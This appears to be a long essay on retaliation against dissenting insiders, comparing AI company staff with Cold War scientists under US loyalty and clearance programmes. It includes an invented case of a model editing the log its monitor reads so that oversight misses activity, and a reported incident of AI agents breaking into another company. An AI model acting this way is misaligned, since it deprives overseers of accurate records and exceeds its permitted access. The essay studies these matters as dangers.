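# Retaliation against dissenting insiders, from Cold War scientists to AI company staff

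## What counts as dissent, silence and retaliation

Retaliation against dissenting insiders means punishing people inside an organisation for disagreeing with its leaders or warning of a danger. It matters most in fields where a few institutions hold most of the technical knowledge. After 1947, US officials examined the loyalty of government scientists and withdrew security clearances from some of them. Since 2024, employees of AI companies have accused their employers of silencing or firing people who raised safety concerns. (An AI company here means a developer of the most capable general AI models, also called a frontier developer or AI lab.) Arguments about such cases often stall because the two sides use the same words to mean different things.

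An invented example helps distinguish dissent, silence and retaliation. Ines, an engineer at an AI company, is testing an unreleased model. In 6 of 200 overnight runs, the model edits the log file that the monitoring software reads, so the software misses part of what happened. The company plans to give the model write access to its training code on Monday. Ines's manager thinks the six runs result from a fault in the test. The plan breaks no law or company rule. Ines can argue with the manager, write to the head of safety, call a regulator or a journalist, resign, or keep quiet and hope that the manager is right.

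### Dissent, warning and disclosure

Ines is an insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or adviser who knows things about an organisation that outsiders cannot see. She dissents if she openly disagrees with a decision or policy of those in charge, for example by telling her manager that Monday's plan is a mistake. She gives a warning if she says that the model could evade its monitoring and do serious damage, even if nobody has broken a rule. Dissent and warnings usually come together, but an engineer who reports a fault that nobody had noticed gives a warning without disagreeing with anyone.

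Dissent is easily confused with disclosure, which means passing non-public information to someone who did not have it. Ines could say in public that her employer is moving too fast without revealing a secret, or send the log files to a journalist without offering an opinion. Most people accept that an employer may keep some information confidential, but far fewer accept that it may forbid disagreement. This gives an employer that wants to punish dissent a reason to call it disclosure, and an employee who has leaked something a reason to call the leak dissent.

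Scholars differ on which disclosures count as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli's 1985 definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, covers current and former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to anyone who may be able to act. A memo to the company's own board could count. A second definition in the same work requires the information to go outside the normal channels. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* requires the recipient, inside or outside the organisation, to be someone the whistleblower is not authorised to contact. Ines's message to the head of safety might be whistleblowing under the first definition and routine reporting under the other two.

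Most of these definitions also assume that somebody has done wrong. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, include even potential danger to the public interest, but only if it comes from professional misconduct or a breach of democratic procedure. Ines has found a danger, but her manager may be acting in good faith. The law has a similar gap, because many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. "Warning" is a better word for what Ines has to say because it doesn't require her to accuse anyone.

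### Silence and agreement

Researchers who study organisations use "voice" narrowly. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defined it as the voluntary communication of suggestions, concerns, problems or opinions to someone higher in the organisation. A later review, Morrison (2022), excluded talk that stays among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. An employee's letter to the head of safety therefore counts as voice, but her grumbling to a friend at lunch does not. Studies that follow this definition measure talk inside a firm, so their results may not apply to an employee who calls a regulator.

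Silence means knowingly withholding a concern. Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, takes the standard definition from Pinder and Harlos, who described people withholding their genuine views from those they believe could change matters. By this definition, a person who says "fine by me" while privately thinking the plan is reckless is silent, but a person with no view to express is not.

Suppose Ines and eleven colleagues meet to discuss Monday's plan, and nobody objects. Some think the plan is safe, some have not read it, and others are worried but stay quiet, perhaps from fear of punishment or from futility, the belief that speaking up would change nothing. To the manager, all twelve appear to agree. An absence of objections is therefore poor evidence that nobody had any, and anyone who wants to measure silence has to find a way to ask people what they held back.

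### Discipline, retaliation and the chilling effect

Retaliation is harming a person because they dissented or gave a warning. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) lists demotion, bullying, dismissal and even imprisonment among the things that whistleblowers suffer. These acts are retaliation only if the dissent or warning was the reason for them.

Suppose the company fires Ines two weeks after her memo, citing a rule against copying internal files to a personal laptop. If she copied the files, and the company fires everyone who does so, this is discipline, even if the timing looks bad. If her colleagues copy files every week and keep their jobs, the rule is a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. A more awkward case falls in between, where Ines did break the rule but the company looked for a breach because of her memo. This is also retaliation, since she would still have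 her job if she hadn't written the memo.

Settling such a question requires knowing who else broke the rule, what happened to them, and when the managers made their decision. The employer usually holds those records, and the public gets two incompatible accounts. In 2026, for example, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety staff for mishandling sensitive information, and they called that reason a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

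A chilling effect is silence among people who have not been punished themselves but have seen punishment or fear it. It can begin without any punishment, if a rumour or a threatening contract clause frightens people enough. It can also fail to appear after a punishment, if colleagues become angry and speak up more. Counting dismissals therefore does not measure it. Nor does it depend on whether a dismissal was unjust. If Ines's colleagues wrongly believe that the company fired her for the memo, they will still keep their own worries to themselves.

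A chilling effect is hard to measure even with good records. If the team used to file four safety concerns a month and files none after Ines leaves, the count alone doesn't show whether her colleagues are frightened or the company has fixed the problems.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The best-known terms for studying discontent come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and readier to press. An organisation also learns more from voice than from exit. In a follow-up with the same title, Hirschman (1974) contrasted the rich detail of voice with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He expected people to prefer voice when the public interest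 is at stake. Customers would stop buying a food that tastes worse, for example, but protest about one that endangers health. He also expected people to prefer voice where producers do not yet know how to make a product well. Both conditions hold for advanced AI, which is some reason to expect protest from its builders.

Hirschman's scheme fits employees less neatly than customers, because an employer can dismiss an employee for complaining, and an employee may take loyalty to mean keeping quiet. Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018), in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*, find two places for silence in the scheme. Some workers leave because they have no voice. Others stay, suffer quietly and hope that things will improve, which looks like loyalty from the outside.

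A public resignation is exit, because the person no longer works there, and it is also voice if the person says why. Hirschman saw that the two could occur together, and described a project by Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband on resignations from high office in the United States and Britain since 1900. One of its main questions was whether officials had left with "reasoned declarations of dissent" or in silence, and whether this affected their chances of returning to public office.

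A public resignation is best understood as exit combined with a final use of voice. It falls outside Morrison's definition because it addresses the public rather than a superior. It also ends the insider's access. If Ines resigns on Friday with an open letter, she can describe the six runs, subject to any confidentiality agreement she signed, but she will not learn what the model does on Monday. If she resigns without giving a reason, the company learns only that she has left.

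### Why AI insiders know what outsiders do not

Outsiders matter less than they could because they mostly cannot see what Ines sees, starting with the models themselves. AI companies use highly capable models internally, sometimes before release, to write code and help with research on the next models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this use is hard to observe. When a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors look into it. None of this happens with internal use, so the public learns only what the company chooses to tell it. The system Ines uses may also behave very differently from the public product that outsiders can test. Companies often use "helpful-only" models, which they train to comply with any request, and may let internal systems read private code or start training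 runs.

Regulators get more information from other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper note that the American nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. They argue that the problem in AI is circular, because oversight requires information that companies can only be compelled to disclose if oversight already exists.

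Internal tests are a second kind of private knowledge. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the risks of automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on evidence that the company had not published, namely internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey. METR is a nonprofit and an outside evaluator, meaning an independent organisation that a developer lets examine its models, records or safety practices. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey was little help in judging the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Ordinary readers could see only the company's summary of the results.

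Much of the important information is more mundane than a test score. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that companies should reveal, including how long models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool its monitors. Engineers learn such facts in their ordinary work.

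Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of safeguards could help attackers evade them, and that news of a big shift towards internal use could push competitors to hurry. They also mention a much less respectable reason, which is that admitting to little human oversight could attract regulators. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued instead that whistleblowers become more valuable where trade secrecy hides crucial information.

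Public disclosure may also be shrinking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they reveal, reported that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, which may explain part of the drop.

Incidents follow the same pattern. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the scale of the attack. NPR reported that they worked with internal records OpenAI had allowed them to see.

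That access lets outsiders see more than they once did. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing further that was important to its conclusions. The evaluators tested the most capable internal models at all four companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But the companies had agreed to give them access and could also approve which non-public evidence was published, as METR explained when it announced the work.

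Insiders have access, but they can still misjudge what they see. They can miss problems that a visitor notices. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Insiders can also raise false alarms, and Ines's manager may be right about the six runs. Ines's warning is still a reason for someone to look, and if she keeps it to herself, nobody outside will know to do so.

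### Limits of the comparison with Cold War science

Like AI company staff, American government scientists of the late 1940s and 1950s were insiders with rare knowledge of a dangerous technology. Their experience is the fullest record of what punishment does to such a group, but the two groups differed in ways that affect what can be learned from it.

The first difference is that the state punished Cold War scientists, while AI researchers mostly face retaliation from private companies. The government judged scientists through the federal loyalty programme that President Truman created in 1947 and the clearance system that ran beside it. A private company can take away a job and perhaps valuable shares, but it cannot declare anyone a danger to the nation. But the American constitution limits how officials may punish speech, and those limits don't apply to private employers. *The California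 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the leading models.

Secrecy rules differed too. The state decided what a weapons scientist could not say, and a scientist who said it risked prison. An AI company protects its secrets mainly through contracts and trade secret law, and the usual penalty for revealing them is dismissal or a lawsuit. AI researchers can also use published work to discuss the dangers of their field in general terms, and need company secrets only to show that a particular model is dangerous. The difference is smaller when an AI company does classified work for the government, because the state again decides who may do the job.

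The hardest difference to weigh is whether the expert can work elsewhere. A weapons physicist who lost a clearance could no longer work in the field, since the government and its contractors were the only employers. An AI researcher can go to a competitor, a university or an outside evaluator. Hirschman's work gives reason to doubt that these options leave AI staff with less to fear and more willing to speak. He argued that people with nowhere to go speak up with special energy, and Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, defends a similar view against recent writers who trace all power to the ability to leave easily. An unhappy researcher with three job offers may take one of them instead of speaking up. And because only a few companies build the most capable models, a researcher who leaves for a university loses access to the systems that caused the worry, even though their career continues.

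## Loyalty reviews and security clearances for scientists after 1947

After 1947, American scientists who worked for the government, or on its secrets, could face two separate inquiries, one into their loyalty and one for a security clearance. A loyalty review assessed whether an employee was loyal to the state, usually from their beliefs and associations. Any federal worker could lose their job over it, whether or not they handled secrets. A security clearance is official permission to see secret information. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme from the army at the start of 1947, granted clearances for atomic secrets. Politicians often treated the two inquiries as the same, but a scientist could pass one and fail the other. The physicist Edward Condon passed both, but his troubles lasted into the mid-1950s.

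### Two systems with different questions

President Truman created the loyalty programme in March 1947 with *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library copy). The order required an investigation of everyone entering civilian employment in the executive branch, and required departments to send the FBI the names of all their existing staff. It applied equally to physicists and filing clerks, and affected over two million employees, according to the encyclopedia entry *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*. vLex's *Loyalty-Security Programs* explains that Truman wanted to forestall harsher action by Congress.

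The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive's copy) gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) power over clearances for "restricted data", which meant nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. Contractors could not give anyone access to such data until the FBI had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had decided that access would not endanger the country's defence or security. The rule affected many people outside government because companies and universities ran the AEC's laboratories under contract. According to the National Archives' *Classification 116*, the FBI investigated these contractors' employees as well as the AEC's own.

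The Atomic Energy Commission had to consider more than loyalty. A heavy drinker or a careless talker could be loyal and still be unreliable with secrets. When the commission ruled against the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954, it described disloyalty as one of several possible grounds for denying clearance.

The two systems also carried different penalties. Federal employees whose department judged them disloyal lost their jobs. A contractor's employee who failed to get clearance lost access to restricted data but could stay if the employer had other work. Walter Gellhorn, a law professor at Columbia University, described both systems in his 1950 study *Security, Loyalty, and Science*. In *A State of Rumor* (Wang, 2016), the historian Jessica Wang still cites it for how the systems worked.

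### How a case proceeded

Suppose a metallurgist named Martin, who works at a government laboratory, paid dues in 1938 to a relief fund for Spain. The Attorney General later put the fund on a list of subversive organisations. When Martin's department sends in its staff list, the FBI finds his name in the fund's records and notifies the department, which asks for a full investigation. Agents interview his acquaintances, and a former neighbour says he used to talk like a Communist.

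Truman's order let the FBI withhold the neighbour's name, even from the department, if it gave officials enough information to weigh the source and stated in writing that secrecy was essential. Martin's judges might therefore have to evaluate a remark without knowing who had made it. This was a serious weakness, because the FBI also passed on uncorroborated reports, as it did in Condon's case.

If the department went ahead, it sent Martin a written statement of charges, with as much detail as it thought security allowed. It could suspend him at any point before it decided. He could reply in writing and then appear with a lawyer and witnesses before a loyalty board of at least three people from his department. A friend might testify that Martin had lost interest in the fund by 1940. But the order gave him no right to question the neighbour, and he might never learn the neighbour's name.

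If the board recommended removal, Martin could appeal to the head of the department and then to a Loyalty Review Board at the Civil Service Commission, which could only give advice. The right to all of this before he lost his job was real protection, though its value depended on how much of the case against him he could see.

The AEC's procedure started with fewer safeguards. During the war, the army had dismissed or transferred people it did not trust without review. The AEC experimented with review boards in 1947, and in April 1948 it adopted an interim procedure much like Martin's. An employee whose clearance was in doubt received a written notice, a hearing before a local board and an appeal to a board in Washington, after which the AEC's general manager decided. Job applicants had no right to a hearing until September 1950, so before then a young physicist could lose a post because of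 an FBI report without a chance to answer it.

The AEC's hearings had the same problem with unnamed informants. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), which concerned an engineer at a private firm, the Supreme Court found that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised officials to deny people the chance to confront their accusers. The AEC then became the first agency to grant that right, with a few exceptions, according to *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976), which was written by an AEC security officer.

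### How the burden moved to the employee

The test the board applied at the end mattered more than the procedure. In 1947 the board needed "reasonable grounds" for believing that the employee was disloyal. Wulf explains that officials took this to require an actual finding of disloyalty. Dues paid nine years earlier and a neighbour's remark would probably not have been enough to remove Martin, since any uncertainty worked in his favour.

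In April 1951, *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) changed the test so that a department could remove anyone about whom there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved". The phrase comes from criminal trials, but there a reasonable doubt leads to acquittal. A board that thought Martin was probably loyal could now remove him if it could not quite dismiss the neighbour's remark.

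Two years later, President Eisenhower went further with *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953), which replaced Truman's programme and required that a person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". It combined disloyalty with other grounds for judging someone unsuitable, including drunkenness, mental illness and what it called "sexual perversion". Department heads had to suspend an employee immediately if they thought national security required it. The Loyalty Review Board stopped accepting new appeals.

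The new order also required departments to review the case of everyone who had undergone a full investigation under Truman's order, and to judge it again unless it had already been judged by an equally strict test. Martin might have convinced a board in 1948 and then had to answer questions about the same dues and the same neighbour in 1953.

Ralph Brown concluded in *Loyalty and Security* (1958), which Wulf quotes, that the later tests left more for the employee to prove and put "a heavier onus on the administrator who clears him". Officials had good reason to expect more trouble from a generous decision than from a harsh one, because Congress was more likely to challenge them for clearing a spy than for dismissing a loyal scientist. In 1949, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the AEC of "incredible mismanagement", and a congressional committee heard complaints about lax clearances and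 fellowships for Communists. Although the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the wartime bomb project, thought the senator's case unimpressive, the accusations showed the risk officials took in granting clearances.

By the end of 1953 the two systems had partly merged. That December, the AEC's letter of charges to Oppenheimer cited both the 1946 Act and Eisenhower's order (*Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer*, 1953, reproduced by Famous Trials).

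### How many people lost their jobs

Between 1947 and 1953, investigators referred reports on 26,236 people to the loyalty programme's boards, according to Wulf's totals. The government removed or refused to hire 560 of them on loyalty grounds, about one in fifty. The army dealt with another 569 under separate security laws. A further 18,279 had won their cases or were still waiting for a decision when the programme ended.

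The remaining 6,828 cases stopped because applicants withdrew, about twelve for every person the programme removed or turned away. Some may have had something to hide. Others may have found another job during a slow investigation, or decided that a government post was not worth an interrogation about their friends. The totals do not separate these groups, so they cannot show how many disloyal people the programme deterred or how many loyal ones it drove off.

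They also cover federal workers of every kind, not just scientists, and leave out the contractors' employees who staffed the AEC's laboratories.

Defenders of the programme could cite the low rate of removal as evidence of restraint, while critics could say that the government had investigated a great many people to very little purpose. An official committee had made much the same criticism of an earlier effort. In 1942, 36 people lost their jobs after the FBI looked into several thousand complaints about federal employees, and the committee called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended". Truman's programme, which began five years later, was far larger.

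### Oak Ridge and Robert Vought

The AEC inherited thousands of people from the wartime project and let them keep working while the FBI reinvestigated them. In 1948 the AEC brought charges against scientists at Oak Ridge, its laboratory in Tennessee. The hearings were private, but the Association of Oak Ridge Engineers and Scientists printed the charges in its bulletin. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project, republished them in July with a report on the hearings. This let scientists elsewhere see what the AEC counted against a person.

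There were grounds for suspecting that politics lay behind the 1948 charges, but their timing alone does not make them retaliation. In June 1946, while Oak Ridge scientists were campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy, investigators from the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which hunted for Communist influence in American life, looked into the scientists' political activities. The 1948 charges, however, came from the AEC, which the campaign had helped to create and which had no obvious reason to punish its own supporters.

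Departures from Oak Ridge that year are poor evidence too. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how some of the scientists were already talking of resigning because the AEC had brought in a new industrial contractor. By March 1948 the AEC had still not chosen an architect-engineer for the new laboratory it had promised them. A physicist who left in June might have been afraid of the investigators or tired of the crumbling temporary buildings.

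In 1948 the AEC questioned the clearance of another physicist, Robert Vought. It gave him a hearing and a list of charges, which was supposed to let him prepare a defence. But much of the discussion at the hearing concerned a 1945 seminar series he had taken part in with his doctoral adviser, William Stephens, and Wang points out that the seminars were not on the list.

In February 1949 the AEC's director of security wrote to Vought that employing him on secret work "would not have endangered the common defense and security". Vought had won, but he had already taken a job outside the AEC's control. Wang notes that in later years the AEC would have refused him a hearing because his new job would have made the question moot.

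Vought's case also shows how much a count of dismissals can miss. The AEC investigated him and found nothing wrong, but by the time it finished, he no longer needed the clearance and the AEC had lost a physicist.

### Edward Condon

Condon was a far more prominent target. He directed the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. As a federal employee he came under the loyalty programme, and he needed the AEC's clearance to see atomic secrets. He had helped draft the 1946 Act, and he argued in public that secrecy could not preserve America's lead, because scientists in other countries would make the same discoveries. He wanted more scientific exchange with the Soviet Union.

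J. Parnell Thomas, the Republican congressman who became chairman of HUAC in 1947, had fought hard against civilian control of atomic energy. *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) recounts that Thomas began feeding stories about Condon to a Washington newspaper that spring. In May the Secretary of Commerce, Averell Harriman, asked the FBI for everything it had on Condon. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, replied with a confidential summary of uncorroborated reports from unnamed informants.

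The Commerce Department's loyalty board cleared Condon on 24 February 1948. Six days later HUAC published a report that called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The report relied on his acquaintances and his membership of the American-Soviet Science Society, which exchanged openly available research, and accused him of no unlawful act. It also cited his pending AEC clearance against him, though only a routine backlog had delayed it.

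HUAC's most alarming charge against Condon came from extracts it had obtained from Hoover's letter. The committee quoted a sentence saying that Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, in which Hoover said there was no evidence that these contacts had anything to do with spying. Someone, apparently in the Commerce Department, leaked the missing sentence to the press.

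Truman then forbade departments to give loyalty files to Congress, arguing that disclosure would violate employees' civil rights and harm the FBI's work. The rule was reasonable and meant to protect employees, but in Condon's case it helped his accusers. HUAC said it would gladly give him a hearing once it had the letter, and asked what the administration was hiding. In May Condon himself asked for the letter's release, but Truman refused.

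For a while Condon seemed to have won anyway. The AEC cleared him in 1948 and said it had "no question whatever" about his loyalty. The American Physical Society and other scientific bodies backed him, and Truman greeted him on stage that September while denouncing smears against scientists. Thomas was soon in federal prison for padding his payroll. Up to that point, Condon's case reflected well on the reviews, which had examined an outspoken critic of official secrecy twice and found in his favour both times.

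But a cleared scientist could be investigated again. In April 1951 Richard Vail, another member of HUAC, revived the charges against Condon, and around the same time changes to the loyalty programme required the Commerce Department to review his loyalty again. Condon left the government in August for Corning Glass Works, partly because he dreaded another fight and partly for the good pay. HUAC finally questioned him for six hours in September 1952 and produced no evidence of wrongdoing.

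Condon's last clearance dispute came in 1954. He had applied for clearance to work on a secret navy project at Corning, and the navy granted it in June. In October the *Washington Post* reported the decision, and the Secretary of the Navy suddenly revoked the clearance. Vice President Richard Nixon, who was campaigning in Montana, publicly took credit. Condon pointed out that four boards had already cleared him and at first seemed ready to face a fifth. In December he gave up, saying he was unwilling to go on with "a potentially indefinite series of reviews and re-reviews". He left Corning for university life, where he lost more than one post because of the old accusations.

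HUAC's campaign seems to have been at least partly retaliation for dissent. Its report cited a March 1946 speech in which Condon called for scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union, and Wang regards his internationalism as the real source of the committee's anger. She also gives other motives, including HUAC's request for a record budget and the approaching election. The boards behaved much better than the committee, but the loyalty programme produced the file that HUAC quoted. Officials could also reopen a case at any time, so his accusers did not need a ruling against him.

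### Whether the reviews could have caught spies

The people who built the loyalty review and clearance systems were responding to a real danger. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had gone to prison in 1946 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, confessed to giving the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb. Investigators later identified two other wartime sources at Los Alamos, the army machinist David Greenglass and the young physicist Theodore Hall.

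It was reasonable to consider scientists' politics when looking for potential spies. Wang, who is critical of the reviews, acknowledges that Soviet intelligence recruited members of the American Communist Party as spies. Officials also could not always rely on criminal trials. The FBI suspected the Berkeley physicist Joseph Weinberg of wartime espionage, but its main evidence came from an illegal wiretap and could not support charges, according to the Nuclear Museum. If officials had needed a conviction before acting, they would have had to leave a man like Weinberg with access to secrets. It is fair to require less proof for refusing a clearance than for a conviction, because the refusal takes away a person's job rather than their liberty.

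Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* describes scientists as uniformly scornful of the idea that there was a great atomic secret to steal. They were right that secrecy could only delay a Soviet bomb. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) suggests that the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies. But two or three years is a long time in an arms race, and a government could reasonably want that delay.

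It is harder to say whether reviews of belief and association could have stopped the leaks. Fuchs had joined the Communist Party in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933, so a check on his past should have raised an alarm. British security officers had reports of his communism but let him work anyway, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurances about him. By the time Truman signed the loyalty order, Fuchs had gone back to Britain, where neither American system applied to him. Codebreakers eventually exposed him by reading old Soviet telegrams.

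A decent background check would probably have found that Greenglass had belonged to the Young Communist League, but Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos and had very little past to investigate. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him.

A clue that helps investigators find spies can still be a bad test for removing people. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 scientists include 5 spies, and 500 of the scientists once belonged to a left-wing group. If 4 of the spies are among those 500, a former member is 76 times as likely to be a spy as a scientist who never belonged, but 496 of the 500 are still innocent. An investigator who treats membership as a reason to look harder may catch four spies. One who treats it as sufficient grounds for removal also removes 496 loyal scientists and misses the fifth spy. The 1947 test at least required the board to believe something about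 the individual, while the 1953 test made it much easier to remove all 500.

The loyalty programme had a poor record of finding spies. Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the investigations had not uncovered a single case of espionage. The programme may have deterred some spies from applying, which the records would not show, but that possibility is a weak justification for investigating every federal employee.

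The government could have adopted a narrower security system. In 1949 the Federation of American Scientists admitted that scientists had protested loudly against security measures without proposing anything better, and it asked Truman to set up a commission on science and national security. In 1952 a committee of the National Security Council advised that a national security test should apply only to sensitive posts. Wulf recounts that the drafters of Eisenhower's order ignored this advice and applied the test to every federal job. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 1956 in *Cole v. Young*.

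## The Oppenheimer hearing and the penalty for unwelcome advice

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, lost his security clearance in 1954, less than five years after he advised against building the hydrogen bomb. His advice had angered powerful people, but his case is harder to judge than Condon's because he admitted lying to a security officer about an attempt at espionage.

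Oppenheimer's accusers treated three different complaints as one. Disloyalty means wanting to help another country against one's own. A security risk is someone who might reveal secrets deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. Unwelcome advice is honest advice that the people in charge dislike or later regret. An adviser can be badly wrong about a weapon and still be loyal and discreet. Officials who lose faith in an adviser's judgement can stop asking for it. As the physicist Isidor Rabi said at the hearing, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (reprinted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

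### The advice of October 1949

Two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". Such a bomb uses an ordinary atomic explosion to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, so the bomb's power had no natural upper limit. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that the bomb would probably be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years.

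Eight of the nine members attended, and none supported the effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build the weapon. They argued that it could become "a weapon of genocide" and that American restraint would set an example. They thought the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built one anyway. Rabi and Enrico Fermi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. In the same report, the members asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for faster work on battlefield atomic weapons, so they were not trying to disarm the country.

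The majority's statement went beyond opposing a crash programme, although Oppenheimer's defenders often say he opposed nothing more. When the AEC's lawyer asked him under cross-examination whether the statement had opposed only a crash programme, he replied, "No. It opposed the program," according to the transcript extract in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He also testified that the committee had told the AEC its opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

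President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. Oppenheimer stayed on as chairman until 1952. He later testified that by 1951 the programme had become "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. But he kept giving advice that annoyed the Air Force and its allies. He favoured small battlefield weapons over relying solely on huge bombs, supported spending on air defence, and argued that the public should know more about the arms race.

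### The suspension and the charges

In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to J. Edgar Hoover at the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. An AEC security official dismissed the letter as a rehash of old material, but on 3 December President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Polenberg thinks the administration worried less about Oppenheimer than about Senator Joseph McCarthy, who could attack it for doing nothing.

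Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, and Kenneth Nichols, its general manager, showed Oppenheimer a draft of the charges on 21 December. They gave him about a day to choose between a hearing and giving up his consultant's contract, which had six months left. He refused to resign because he thought resigning would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve.

Nichols's letter contained 24 items. The first 23 mainly concerned Communist friends, relatives, donations and meetings, mostly from before 1943. In the last, Nichols accused Oppenheimer of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, continuing to do so after Truman's decision, and turning other scientists against it. Parts of this last item alleged misconduct, but other parts only described advice that the AEC had asked him for.

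The most damaging item concerned Haakon Chevalier, a close friend of Oppenheimer's who taught French at Berkeley. In late 1942 or early 1943 an acquaintance, George Eltenton, asked Chevalier to find out whether Oppenheimer would pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer flatly refused. He waited months before telling Colonel Boris Pash, an army security officer, and then withheld Chevalier's name and invented a story about three approaches. He named Chevalier in December 1943, when his military superior, General Leslie Groves, ordered him to. In 1946 he told the FBI that the story he had given Pash was false.

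### An unequal hearing

The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a three-member board of Gordon Gray, Thomas Morgan and the chemist Ward Evans. The process was generous to Oppenheimer in some ways. He had four lawyers, called as many witnesses as he liked and could question everyone who testified against him. His chief counsel, Lloyd Garrison, thanked the board for its consideration.

Garrison did not know that the FBI, at Strauss's request, had bugged the defence lawyers' offices and tapped Oppenheimer's telephones. In the first half of 1954, an FBI liaison officer carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or to Roger Robb, the trial lawyer Strauss had hired to present the AEC's case, according to a web history also called *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Strauss had chosen the board's members, and they spent the week before the hearing reading the files with Robb,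 with the defence excluded.

Garrison asked in advance for documents, including the records of Oppenheimer's 1947 clearance, and Nichols refused. Robb then had some of the withheld papers declassified on the spot and used them to surprise witnesses, whose memory lapses could look like dishonesty. Nichols answered that Garrison had at first declined to apply for a clearance and then asked for one only in late March, too late for the checks. This was true, but Robb's own clearance had taken eight days.

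The hearing was supposed to be confidential, and Gray assured witnesses of this more than thirty times. In June the AEC published the 992-page transcript anyway, with the secret passages cut. The Energy Department has since released the whole text, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*.

The best-known witness against Oppenheimer was Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal but would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Gray then asked whether granting clearance would endanger the country. Teller replied that he saw no reason to deny it based on intent, but that denial would be wiser if the question was Oppenheimer's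 "wisdom and judgment" since 1945. With that second point, Teller treated bad advice as a reason to withhold secrets.

Physicists shunned Teller for this testimony, but it probably changed little. Wellerstein (2012), in *Edward Teller on "Loyalty" (1948)*, finds no sign that it swayed the board. He thinks Oppenheimer hurt his own case more than any other witness did, because his 230 pages of testimony revealed inconsistencies, poor judgement and lies.

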